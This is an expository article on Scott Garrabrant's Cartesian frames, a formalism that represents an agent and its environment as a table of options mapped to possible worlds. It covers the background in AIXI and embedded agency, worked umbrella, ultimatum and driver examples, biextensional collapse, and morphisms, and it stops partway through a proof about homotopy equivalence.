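# Cartesian frames as a formal way of separating an agent from its environment

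## Why the line between agent and environment needs a theory

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of what an agent can do, where an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The frame is a table. Each row is one way the agent can choose to be, each column is one way everything outside the agent can be, and each cell holds the world that results from the pair. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the framework in October 2020.

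Most formal models of agents start with the agent already separated from its environment. Problems with this approach led Garrabrant to treat the separation as a choice, so that a modeller could draw the boundary in different ways and compare them.

### The usual model, and AIXI

In the older model, an agent and an environment take turns. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter built a theory of ideal intelligence on this model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where he calls it the cybernetic or agent model. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes each cycle. In cycle k, the agent picks an action by applying a rule, called its policy, to the whole history so far. The environment returns a perception based on that history and the action, and cycle k+1 starts. Each perception includes a number, the reward, and the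 agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries perceptions back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so the environment can affect the agent's computation only through the perceptions it sends.

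AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for this model, the one that does best on average when it has no idea which environment it faces. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line, which is easier to read as two. The first gives a weight M to each complete history h, a list of the actions, observations and rewards of every cycle from 1 to m, the last cycle of the agent's life:

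$$M(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) for its length in bits. The sum collects every program that would answer the actions in h with exactly the observations and rewards in h, and it weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments count for far more. The second line picks the action for cycle k:

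$$\text{action}_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} R(h)\, M(h)$$

Here a is an action, x is a perception (the observation and reward of one cycle together), and R(h) is the total reward from cycle k to cycle m. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs represent looking ahead, as in chess. The agent takes the best action on each of its own turns and averages over the possible perceptions on each of the environment's turns. The formula needs no separate mechanism for learning, because programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum.

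An action might be a limb movement, an observation might be a camera image, and a reward might be +1 for winning a game of chess. The formula has no meaning until someone specifies the set of possible actions and the set of possible perceptions, and both sets then stay the same for the agent's whole life.

AIXI is a definition that no computer can run exactly, but the way it separates agent from environment is ordinary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation with well-defined channels as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) still begins by defining an interface of actions and observations.

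### Agents inside the world

Garrabrant opens *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) by criticizing traditional models of agency, partly because they treat agent and environment as basic ingredients with a simple, stable input-output relation, whereas real agents are parts of the world they act on.

Garrabrant had worked out this complaint earlier with his MIRI colleague Abram Demski, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and touches it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it.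 She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

The five-and-ten problem shows that this difficulty is mathematical as well as philosophical. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. A standard way to value the other option is to calculate the average payoff given that it takes the $5, which means dividing by the probability that it takes the $5. That probability is zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

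Demski and Garrabrant describe a version of this problem in which the agent is a program that searches for proofs about what each bill would earn it. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing" would make the program take the $5. The sentence would then be true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the sentence itself. So, with enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

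AIXI has a related difficulty when its environment contains another AIXI. Its guarantees cover environments that a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is outside that class, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that any analysis that assumes the true environment belongs to the class then no longer applies.

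Hutter does not dispute the diagnosis. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and use the video-game comparison themselves. They then try the most direct repair, an agent that predicts both its actions and its perceptions with one set of rules. Even in an environment where each perception just copies the preceding action, the repaired agent's predictions never settle on the right answer for some sequences of actions. Those sequences are worst cases, though, and the agent might never produce them if it chose its own actions. A rescaled version of the predictor does learn every deterministic environment.

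Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older repair by MIRI researchers, which adds a device called a reflective oracle to the environments under consideration. The agent and environment then have the same level of computability, which solves the problem of the second AIXI. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would handle an agent that rewrites itself. Both repairs change what the agent believes about its environment but keep the two streams of actions and perceptions, so the line between agent and environment stays where it was.

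### One division and one level of detail

Garrabrant's other complaint is about how traditional models draw the line between agent and environment. He writes that they assume one way of dividing the world into variables (separate quantities, such as "the action" or "the weather") and offer no way to switch to a different division or level of description. In his example, a speaker's output could be either the movement of the mouth or the words. Anyone building a model with fixed outputs has to choose between them first. Either choice would suit some purposes, but making it doesn't reveal anything about the speaker.

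The same problem arises in research on reinforcement learning. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also discuss an example from the researcher Nan Jiang, in which a learning program processes its observations through a neural network, a stack of layers of simple calculations. The agent could be all of the layers and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Jiang proved that the choice affects quantities people care about, including which policy is best.

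Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency as a whole depends on a frame of reference. Whether a thermostat is an agent, for example, depends on where one draws its boundary, what counts as the source of an action, which goals count as real and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their argument about the boundary is the strongest of the four because Jiang's proof supports it. The rest is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame to future work. Garrabrant's framework supplies such a definition for the boundary but does not address goals.

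Choosing a level of detail raises a similar problem. A physicist might describe a room particle by particle and a tenant might call it "too cold", and both descriptions can be correct. Demski and Garrabrant list moving between such models as an open problem for embedded agents, which lack the resources to use the particle-by-particle model.

### Possible worlds, decision matrices and some mathematics

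Garrabrant starts from possible worlds and brings in the agent afterwards. A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at whatever level of detail the modeller has picked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* notes that battles won might have been lost and species that survived might have died off, but that however things had gone, they would have formed a single all-inclusive situation. Philosophers argue about whether the other worlds exist in any sense, but Cartesian frames need only a set of them, written W.

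The table comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, where it is known as a decision matrix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this one:

| | it rains | it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| take umbrella | encumbered, dry | encumbered, dry |
| leave umbrella | wet | free, dry |

In a decision table, rows are acts, columns are states of the world, and each cell holds the one outcome of that act in that state. Every act is available in every state. A decision theorist would then assign a value to each outcome and a probability to each state, and work out which act is best on average.

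Both cells in the top row hold the same outcome, although it rains in only one of them. That is fine for someone who cares only about being dry and unencumbered, but a table of possible worlds can distinguish the two cases. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the slides for a talk on 25 October 2020, uses four worlds for a similar story: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). These worlds are enough to illustrate the few pieces of mathematics that the theory relies on.

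- A set is a collection of things in no particular order, such as W = {ur, us, nr, ns}. A subset contains some of them: {ur, us} contains the worlds in which the agent has an umbrella, so it does the work of the statement "the agent has an umbrella".
- A function sends each member of one set to exactly one member of another. The weather function sends ur and nr to "rain", and us and ns to "sun".
- A partition cuts a set into pieces that do not overlap and leave nothing out, such as {ur, nr} and {us, ns}.
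- An equivalence relation is a way of counting things as the same, such as "has the same weather as". Everything must be equivalent to itself, the relation must run both ways, and if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x must be equivalent to z.
- The Cartesian product of two sets, written A × E, is the set of all pairs with one member from each. Two acts and two kinds of weather make four pairs.

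Functions, partitions and equivalence relations often carry the same information. The weather function sorts the four worlds into rainy and sunny, these two groups form a partition, and worlds in the same group are equivalent. Keeping only the weather and ignoring umbrellas gives a less detailed description of the same situation. A Cartesian frame is a function that sends every pair in A × E to a world in W, where A is the set of the agent's options and E is the set of the environment's.

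### History and name

Garrabrant had been developing the ideas for about a year when he published them as a sequence of twelve posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020. They appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers discuss AI safety. His slides list three "conceptual parents": Hutter's agent model, game theory, and the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed how to infer a diagram of causes from statistical relations between variables. Garrabrant hoped to do something comparable for agents, starting from a bare table and inferring inputs, outputs and time from its pattern. He meant the result to replace the cybernetic model, and he asked for collaborators.

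Mathematicians had studied Cartesian frames since 1979 under the name Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because interpreting them as a theory of agency raises different questions.

In September 2021, Garrabrant returned to the subject with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild in *Cartesian Frames*, which presents what they call a "fragment" of the framework to philosophers. The paper concentrates on describing acts at different levels of detail and on how the acts of several agents combine. They observe that decision theory starts with the set of available acts and evaluates them. They wanted tools for studying the acts themselves.

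"Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Inside any one Cartesian frame, the agent is likewise separate from its environment and free to choose. The word "frame" indicates that this separation is a way of looking at a world that contains no such line itself. Many frames can fit the same set of worlds.

Garrabrant's other explanation is an analogy with linear algebra, where a basis is a set of building blocks that gives each vector exactly one description, and a frame is a looser set that may give a vector several. Similarly, a Cartesian frame maps each pair in the Cartesian product A × E to a world, and different pairs may map to the same world. He notes that Cartesian frames are not frames in the linear-algebra sense.

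### What the theory leaves out

The framework contains no utilities, probabilities or account of rational choice. Garrabrant describes it as a calculus of what the agent *could* do, not what it does or should do. For example, if an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella before seeing the weather, the theory can establish that no available option guarantees it an umbrella exactly when it rains. Deciding whether the agent should take the umbrella anyway requires decision theory, and predicting whether it will requires psychology or knowledge of its program. Garrabrant allows that utilities and facts about behaviour might be added later.

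The omission limits what the theory can address. The theory's most basic assumption is that the agent can freely choose among its options, which is what gave Emmy trouble. A frame for the five-and-ten problem would have a row for each bill, but it gives no way to ask how an agent that can read its own source code could regard both choices as open.

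## Writing a situation down as a frame

The definition in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes one line. Given a set of possible worlds W, a Cartesian frame over W is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where A holds the agent's options, E holds the environment's, and the dot is the function from pairs to worlds, which Garrabrant calls the evaluation function. Writing a · e = w means that if the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, world w results. A finite frame fits in a matrix:

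| | e1 | e2 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | w1 | w2 | w3 |
| **a2** | w4 | w5 | w6 |
| **a3** | w7 | w8 | w9 |

Here a3 · e1 = w7.

The dot is a function, so it assigns exactly one world to each pair. A cell therefore can't hold a chance outcome, and if a coin toss affects what happens, heads and tails have to be different columns. The same world can fill several cells, and some worlds in W may fill none. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sets can be infinite, and that the members of W can be utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is) instead of worlds.

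The definition also doesn't require that the "agent" makes choices, so the modeller has to judge whether it does. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the theory in the Alignment Newsletter, deliberately picked the atmosphere as his first example. It "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is Hot if both things happen, Neutral if one does and Cool if neither does. This is a valid frame with two rows and two columns, but Shah comments that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent.

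### Four steps

Suppose someone is leaving home and has to decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing the weather.

The modeller starts by choosing the set of worlds, W, which here can be the four from earlier (ur, us, nr and ns). This choice fixes the level of detail, and the analysis cannot later include a difference that W leaves out. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a set of worlds in which Amy has either a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch. If the set has only one sandwich world, eating a sandwich in red socks and eating one in yellow socks are the same world. The modeller also decides whether a world is a snapshot of one moment or a history lasting years.

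The next step is to list the agent's options, which here are u (take the umbrella) and n (leave it). Listing an option means claiming that the agent is free to take it. According to the Alignment Newsletter, this is why the formalism does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. It describes agency as it seems to whoever is choosing.

Listing the options also sets the boundary between the agent and its environment. In Shah's example of a sports match, if the agent is the whole team, the environment is the playing field and the other team. If the agent is one player, the environment also includes that player's teammates. The match and the possible worlds are the same in both cases.

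The third step is to list the environment's options, r (rain) and s (sun), as columns. Anything outside the agent that affects the world belongs in the columns, including other people and luck. A modeller who includes a column claims that the environment could take that option whichever row the agent picks.

Then the modeller fills every cell:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

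Every cell must contain a world, even if its combination is unlikely, because a frame has no probabilities. If no world fits a cell, one of the lists is wrong.

This frame, which might be called blind, has a different world in each of its four cells, so a world is little more than a record of the two choices. In more interesting frames, the same world appears in more than one cell, and Garrabrant's plan to infer inputs, outputs and time from the table alone relies on these repeats.

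### Seeing the weather first

Now let the person look out of the window before deciding. The worlds and columns stay the same, but the number of rows doubles:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u ↔ r** | ur | ns |
| **u ↔ s** | nr | us |

The double arrow means "if and only if". Under the policy u ↔ r, the person takes the umbrella in the rain, so the row's entry in the rain column is ur. The person leaves it in the sun, so the entry in the sun column is ns.

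The person can still do only two things at the door. The four rows come from choosing one of them for rain and one for sun, and Garrabrant's slides also label the rows uu, nn, un and nu to show this. In general, an agent that chooses among k actions after seeing which of n things has happened has kⁿ options. A frame for someone who picks one of three coats after seeing one of four kinds of weather needs 3⁴ = 81 rows.

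Garrabrant therefore calls the rows "possible agents", meaning ways the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling them actions. Taking the umbrella is an action, and someone following the policy u ↔ r performs it in only one column. The person chooses the policy, which stays the same across the whole row. The set A represents the agent before it chooses, and a single row represents it afterwards.

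An option can also include things that aren't outputs in the usual sense, such as thoughts. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent decides whether to go for a walk or stay at home, and whether to think about green or red. The frame has four rows, although an onlooker would see only two kinds of behaviour.

The options u and n can be treated as basic and the other two built out of them, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that the construction works equally well in reverse. If "match the rain" (u ↔ r) and "match the sun" (u ↔ s) are basic, then always carrying an umbrella is the complicated policy: match the rain if it rains, and match the sun if it is sunny. The matrix is the same either way, and nothing in the theory makes either pair more basic.

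### A meteor before the agent is born

Garrabrant's last version of the story adds a third possibility for the environment, m, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is even born. The resulting world is also called m:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u ↔ r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u ↔ s** | nr | us | m |

The meteor column has an entry for each of the agent's four options, even though the agent never exists in that case, because the function must assign a world to every pair. The options of an agent that is never born make no difference, so every row of the column contains the same world. A frame can therefore cover cases in which its agent is missing. But with this column included, the agent can no longer guarantee that it will carry an umbrella, only that it will carry one unless the meteor strikes.

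### What a column stands for

It is safer to read a column downwards, as a function from the agent's choice to the world, because a label like "rain" makes it look like a plain fact about the world. In the frame where the person sees the weather, column r sends u and u ↔ r to ur, and n and u ↔ s to nr. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the environment as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior".

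With weather, the difference hardly matters. It does matter when the environment contains someone who reacts to the agent, as in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of 12 units of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the only possible offers are 6 and 3. With the proposer as the agent, and the proposer's money written first in each cell, the frame is:

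| | accept either | accept only 6 | accept only 3 | reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **offer 6** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **offer 3** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

The worlds here are pairs of payoffs. "Accept only 6" is a way the responder can be before any offer arrives, just as u ↔ r is a way the person with the umbrella can be before looking outside. Each column already specifies how the responder reacts to each offer, so the proposer's choice does not change which column is the actual one.

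### Dual and image

Garrabrant prints the ultimatum matrix the other way round, with the responder's policies as the rows. Swapping the two sides like this gives the dual of a frame:

$$C^* = (E, A, \star), \qquad e \star a = a \cdot e$$

Taking the dual of a frame swaps its rows and columns, and taking the dual twice gives back the original frame. Because every frame has a dual, every definition about agents has a counterpart for environments. The Alignment Newsletter warns that the counterpart may not have a nice philosophical interpretation.

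In the dual of the blind frame, the weather is the agent and "chooses" between rain and sun, while the person with the umbrella is part of the environment. The dual is mathematically valid, but it swaps two senses of "could". The word expresses a freedom to choose in "I could take the umbrella" and usually expresses ignorance in "it could rain".

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear somewhere in its matrix:

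$$\text{Image}(C) = \{w \in W : a \cdot e = w \text{ for some } a \in A \text{ and } e \in E\}$$

The blind frame and the frame with the window have the same image, {ur, us, nr, ns}, even though one person has twice as many options as the other. So the image shows which worlds the agent and environment can reach together, but not how much power the agent has. A frame and its dual always have the same image because they have the same cells.

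The image can be smaller than W, which is useful for comparing frames. Putting all three umbrella frames over one set of worlds requires five worlds, including m. In the two frames without a meteor, no pair of options produces m.

### The smallest frames

Some frames are extreme cases. A bystander to the umbrella story has one option and no influence, and the environment settles everything:

| | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 |
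|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | ur | nr | us | ns |

The dual has four rows and one column. Its agent is all-powerful and simply picks the world, including the weather.

Garrabrant has a notation for frames like these. For any subset S of W, the frame 1_S has a single row in which each world in S appears once, and ⊥_S has a single column in which each world in S appears once. When S is all of W, he writes just 1 and ⊥. If S is {ur, nr}, the rainy worlds, then 1_S describes a bystander in an environment that guarantees rain. The agent of ⊥_S is committed to rain but free to decide about the umbrella.

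If S is empty, the single-row frame has no columns and is called ⊤, and the single-column frame has no rows and is called 0. The frame with neither rows nor columns is called null.

| Frame | Rows | Columns | Image | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_S | one | one per world in S | S | ⊥_S |
| ⊥_S | one per world in S | one | S | 1_S |
| ⊤ | one | none | empty | 0 |
| 0 | none | one | empty | ⊤ |
| null | none | none | empty | null |

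The frame 0 differs from the bystander, although neither agent can influence anything. The bystander has one way to be, and some world results, whereas the agent of 0 has no way to be, so there is no cell and no world. It is hard to think of a real situation like that. The frame is useful in the algebra, where adding it to another frame changes nothing, much as adding the number 0 leaves a number unchanged.

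### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is leaving out conditional policies, especially ones that look silly. The rows should include everything the agent could do, sensible or not, so the frame for the person at the window needs u ↔ s, taking an umbrella only when it is sunny, as well as u, n and u ↔ r. Without u ↔ s, the weather no longer counts as observable, because the formal test requires a row for every way of combining two options according to the weather. A modeller can check for gaps by taking two rows and looking for a third that copies one of them in the rain and the other in the sun. If u ↔ s is missing, no row copies n in the rain and u in the sun. The opposite mistake is adding u ↔ r to the blind frame, which gives the person information they don't have in the story.

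Another mistake is to list columns that depend on the agent's choice, such as "gets wet" and "stays dry" in the umbrella frame. If an umbrella always keeps its owner dry, no world fits the cell for taking the umbrella and getting wet, and the empty cell shows that the columns are wrong.

The columns can be wrong even when every cell has a world. In the ultimatum game, the columns might be "accepts" and "rejects", and both answers make sense for offers of 6 and 3. But this table covers only responders who would give the same answer to both offers, so it leaves out a responder who would accept 6, an even split, and reject 3. A modeller can catch this by asking whether a column's label would still be true if the agent switched rows. If it might not be, the column should be a policy for responding to the agent, though Newcomb's problem, which involves a prediction of the agent's choice, is harder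 to fix.

Worlds can also be too coarse to record what matters. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway, and they use numbers for how much she likes each outcome as the worlds:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These worlds are detailed enough for comparing the roads. But a 5 could mean the highway or a cloudy drive by the sea, so no set of these worlds corresponds to the statement "she took the highway". A modeller who needs that statement has to use more detailed worlds.

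The problem is harder to spot when several agents are involved. In an example from the Alignment Newsletter, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". Alice's frame is:

| | Bob presses | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **Alice does not** | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame has the same entries as Alice's. Together they have complete control of the button, so the team's frame has two rows and a single column. The two separate frames don't determine the team's frame, because the other person who can press the button in Alice's frame might be Bob or someone else, such as Charlie. The separate frames do determine it if the worlds record who pressed the button (nobody, Alice, Bob or both).

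## Deciding when two frames are the same

When the only worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed", Alice's frame and Bob's frame for the button have the same worlds in the same cells. They differ only in their labels, since the rows are Alice's choices in one and Bob's in the other. Garrabrant counts frames like these as the same. He then adopts a looser standard that also ignores duplicate rows and columns, and uses it to state most of the later theory.

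### Relabelling

Two frames C and D over the same set of worlds are isomorphic, written C ≅ D, if renaming and reordering the rows and columns of C can produce D. The rows of C must pair off one-to-one with the rows of D, with none left over, and so must the columns. Each cell of C must contain the same world as the cell of D in the matching row and column. Renaming does not extend to the worlds, so exchanging "pressed" and "not pressed" in Alice's frame gives a different frame.

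Isomorphism is too strict for most purposes. Suppose the person in the blind umbrella frame can carry the umbrella in either hand, and W still contains only the four worlds from before:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u, left hand** | ur | us |
| **u, right hand** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

This frame has three rows and the blind frame has two, so they are not isomorphic, but the extra row doesn't let the person bring about anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a duplicate row as adding no choice. Columns can also be duplicates. If the meteor could come from either of two directions and both led to the world m, a modeller could write two meteor columns with m in every cell, and the second would be redundant.

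### Merging the duplicates

Two rows are equivalent if they give the same world in every column, and two columns are equivalent if they give the same world in every row:

$$a_0 \sim a_1 \iff a_0 \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e \text{ for every } e \in E$$

$$e_0 \sim e_1 \iff a \cdot e_0 = a \cdot e_1 \text{ for every } a \in A$$

Both are equivalence relations, so they sort the rows into groups and the columns into groups. Write â for the group that contains row a, and ê for the group that contains column e. The biextensional collapse of C, written Ĉ, is the frame that has these groups as its rows and columns:

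$$\hat{C} = (\hat{A}, \hat{E}, \hat{\cdot}), \qquad \hat{a} \;\hat{\cdot}\; \hat{e} = a \cdot e$$

This definition works only if choosing a different member of each group gives the same world. This holds because if a₀ ~ a₁ and e₀ ~ e₁, then a₀ · e₀ = a₁ · e₀ = a₁ · e₁. The first equality replaces a row with its duplicate, and the second does the same for a column.

In practice, collapsing a finite frame means crossing out repeats. Take this one, where x, y and z are worlds:

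| | e1 | e2 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | x | y | x |
| **a2** | x | y | x |
| **a3** | z | y | z |

Rows a1 and a2 match, so one of them can go. Columns e1 and e3 also match, since both read x, x, z from top to bottom. The collapse is:

| | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | x | y |
| **a3** | z | y |

The world y still appears twice because the collapse removes a row or column only if it is identical to another, and these two rows differ in column e1.

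Removing duplicate rows never creates new duplicate columns. If two columns differ, they differ in some row, and that row or a duplicate of it is still in the table after the merging. The same argument, with rows and columns exchanged, shows that removing duplicate columns never creates new duplicate rows. One pass over the rows and one over the columns are therefore enough, and the order doesn't matter.

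Garrabrant calls a frame without duplicate rows or columns biextensional. Logicians use "extensional" for judging things by what they yield, not by what they are called, and "bi" refers to the two sides of the frame. Researchers on Chu spaces had separate names for the two conditions. Michael Barr's *Separability of tensor in Chu categories of vector spaces* (1999) uses "separated" for a condition that, for frames, rules out duplicate rows, and "extensional" for the matching condition on columns.

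Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are isomorphic. To test this, collapse both and see whether reordering makes them match. For example, this frame is equivalent to the three-by-three one above:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | z | y | y |
| **b2** | z | y | y |
| **b3** | x | y | y |

One frame contains six copies of y and the other contains three, so no relabelling could turn one into the other. But their collapses have the same two rows, (z y) and (x y), in opposite orders. Game theorists do something similar when they merge strategies to get the reduced normal form of a game.

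Each class of equivalent frames contains exactly one biextensional frame, up to relabelling. If C is any frame in the class, its collapse Ĉ has no duplicates, so Ĉ is biextensional and collapsing it again changes nothing. C and Ĉ therefore have the same collapse, so Ĉ is also in the class. Any other biextensional frame D in the class is isomorphic to its own collapse, which is isomorphic to Ĉ because D and C are equivalent. So D and Ĉ are the same frame up to relabelling.

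This makes it easy to classify frames in which one side has at most one option. If a frame has a single row, columns with the same world merge, and the frame collapses to 1_S, the bystander's frame, where S is the image. For example, a single-row frame with a hundred columns and four possible worlds is equivalent to one with four columns. A frame with a single column collapses to ⊥_S in the same way. If a frame has columns but no rows, the columns have no cells in which to differ, so they all merge and the frame collapses to 0. A frame with rows but no columns collapses to ⊤. The only biextensional frames with an empty image are 0, ⊤ and null.

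### Maps between frames

Garrabrant has a second definition of the same equivalence, which uses maps between frames. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions. One of them, g, sends each of C's agent options to one of D's. The other, h, runs backwards and sends each of D's environment options to one of C's. They have to satisfy one condition:

$$g : A \to B, \quad h : F \to E, \qquad a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \;\text{ for all } a \in A, f \in F$$

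A row a from C and a column f from D belong to different tables, so they don't share a cell. We can either translate the column back into C and look up a · h(f), or translate the row forward into D and look up g(a) ⋆ f. The condition is that both lookups give the same world.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate morphisms with the driver who was choosing between the seaside road and the highway, and who now discovers a third road. Suppose the new road goes through a forest and is worth 4 to her in the rain and 6 otherwise:

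| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **forest** | 4 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the old frame to this one. The function g sends the seaside road and the highway to themselves, h sends each kind of weather to itself, and the worlds agree because those two rows haven't changed. No morphism goes the other way, because it would have to send the forest road to an old road whose row contains only 4s and 6s, the numbers in the forest road's row, and neither old road has such a row.

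If the new road were worth 5 in all weathers, there would be a morphism back that maps the new road to the highway and everything else to itself. The new row would duplicate the highway's, so the two frames would be biextensionally equivalent. The driver would have learned about another road without gaining a new choice, at least if the worlds are just numbers for how much she likes the result.

A morphism can also drop columns. Suppose a forecast rules out rain, so the driver still has her two original roads but only the cloudy and sunny columns remain. There is a morphism from the original frame to this one, because h only has to map the remaining columns to columns of the original frame. Gaining rows and losing columns both tend to strengthen the agent's position, and morphisms go in that direction. In the umbrella story, there is a morphism from the blind frame to the frame with the window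 but none back, because the blind frame has no row to match u ↔ r, which gives ur in the rain and ns in the sun.

An isomorphism from C to D is a morphism (g, h) in which both g and h are one-to-one and onto. Equivalently, C and D are isomorphic if there are morphisms from C to D and from D to C such that applying one after the other, in either order, returns every row and column to itself.

### Homotopy equivalence

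Merging duplicates requires a condition slightly weaker than cancelling out, because a round trip should be allowed to return a row to a duplicate of itself. To express this, Garrabrant calls two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. The word comes from topology, where two maps are homotopic if one can be continuously deformed into the other.

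Mixing often fails. Garrabrant's example is a two-by-two frame that one can read as calling a coin toss:

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **call heads** | win | lose |
| **call tails** | lose | win |

One morphism from this frame to itself changes nothing. Another swaps the two calls and the two results of the toss, so wins are still wins. A pair that swapped only the results would turn every win into a loss, so it isn't a morphism. The two morphisms are therefore not homotopic.

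When mixing succeeds, all three pairs satisfy the morphism condition, and the conditions link up:

$$a \cdot h_0(f) = g_0(a) \star f = a \cdot h_1(f) = g_1(a) \star f$$

Comparing the first and third terms shows that h₀(f) and h₁(f) are duplicate columns of C, and comparing the second and fourth shows that g₀(a) and g₁(a) are duplicate rows of D. So homotopic morphisms differ only in which duplicates they pick. A morphism from C to itself is therefore homotopic to the identity morphism, which leaves everything in place, exactly when it sends each row to itself or a duplicate.

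C and D are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms φ from C to D and ψ from D to C for which both round trips are homotopic to the identity. Morphisms in both directions aren't enough. The driver's original frame has a morphism to the frame in which the forecast rules out rain, and there is also a morphism back, which sends both roads to the highway and treats every kind of weather as cloudy. It satisfies the morphism condition because every world involved is a 5. But the round trip from the original frame sends the seaside road to the highway, and those rows are not duplicates, so the round trip is not homotopic to the identity. The frames aren't equivalent by the matrix test either, since neither has duplicate rows or columns and one has three columns while the other has two.

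Garrabrant and colleagues prove that homotopy equivalence and biextensional equivalence are the same relation. The first of the proof's two main parts shows that every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse.

The first pair of maps, from C to Ĉ, sends each row to its group. Its column map runs the other way, from Ĉ to C, and sends each group of columns to one chosen member. The second pair, from Ĉ to C, sends each group of rows to one chosen member and each column of C to its group. Both pairs are morphisms because replacing a row or column with a duplicate never changes the world. The round trip starting from Ĉ takes each group to one of its members and back to the group, so it is the identity. The round trip starting from C takes each row to the chosen member of its group, which is a duplicate of the original row. In the three-by-three example, if the chosen row is a1, the trip sends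 a2 to a1 and leaves a1 and a3 alone. Both round trips are therefore homotopic to the identity.

The other part shows that if C and D are biextensional and homotopy equivalent, they are isomorphic. The equivalence gives a function g from the rows of C to the rows of D, and a function j from the rows of D to the rows of C. For each row a of C, j(g(a)) must be a duplicate of a. C has no duplicate rows, so j(g(a)) = a. The same reasoning in D shows that g(j(b)) = b for every row b. So g matches the rows of C one-to-one with the rows of D, and the same argument applies to the columns.

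One more fact joins the parts: homotopy equivalence passes along a chain. Morphisms send duplicate rows to duplicate rows, because if a and a′ are duplicates, then

$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f) = a' \cdot h(f) = g(a') \star f$$

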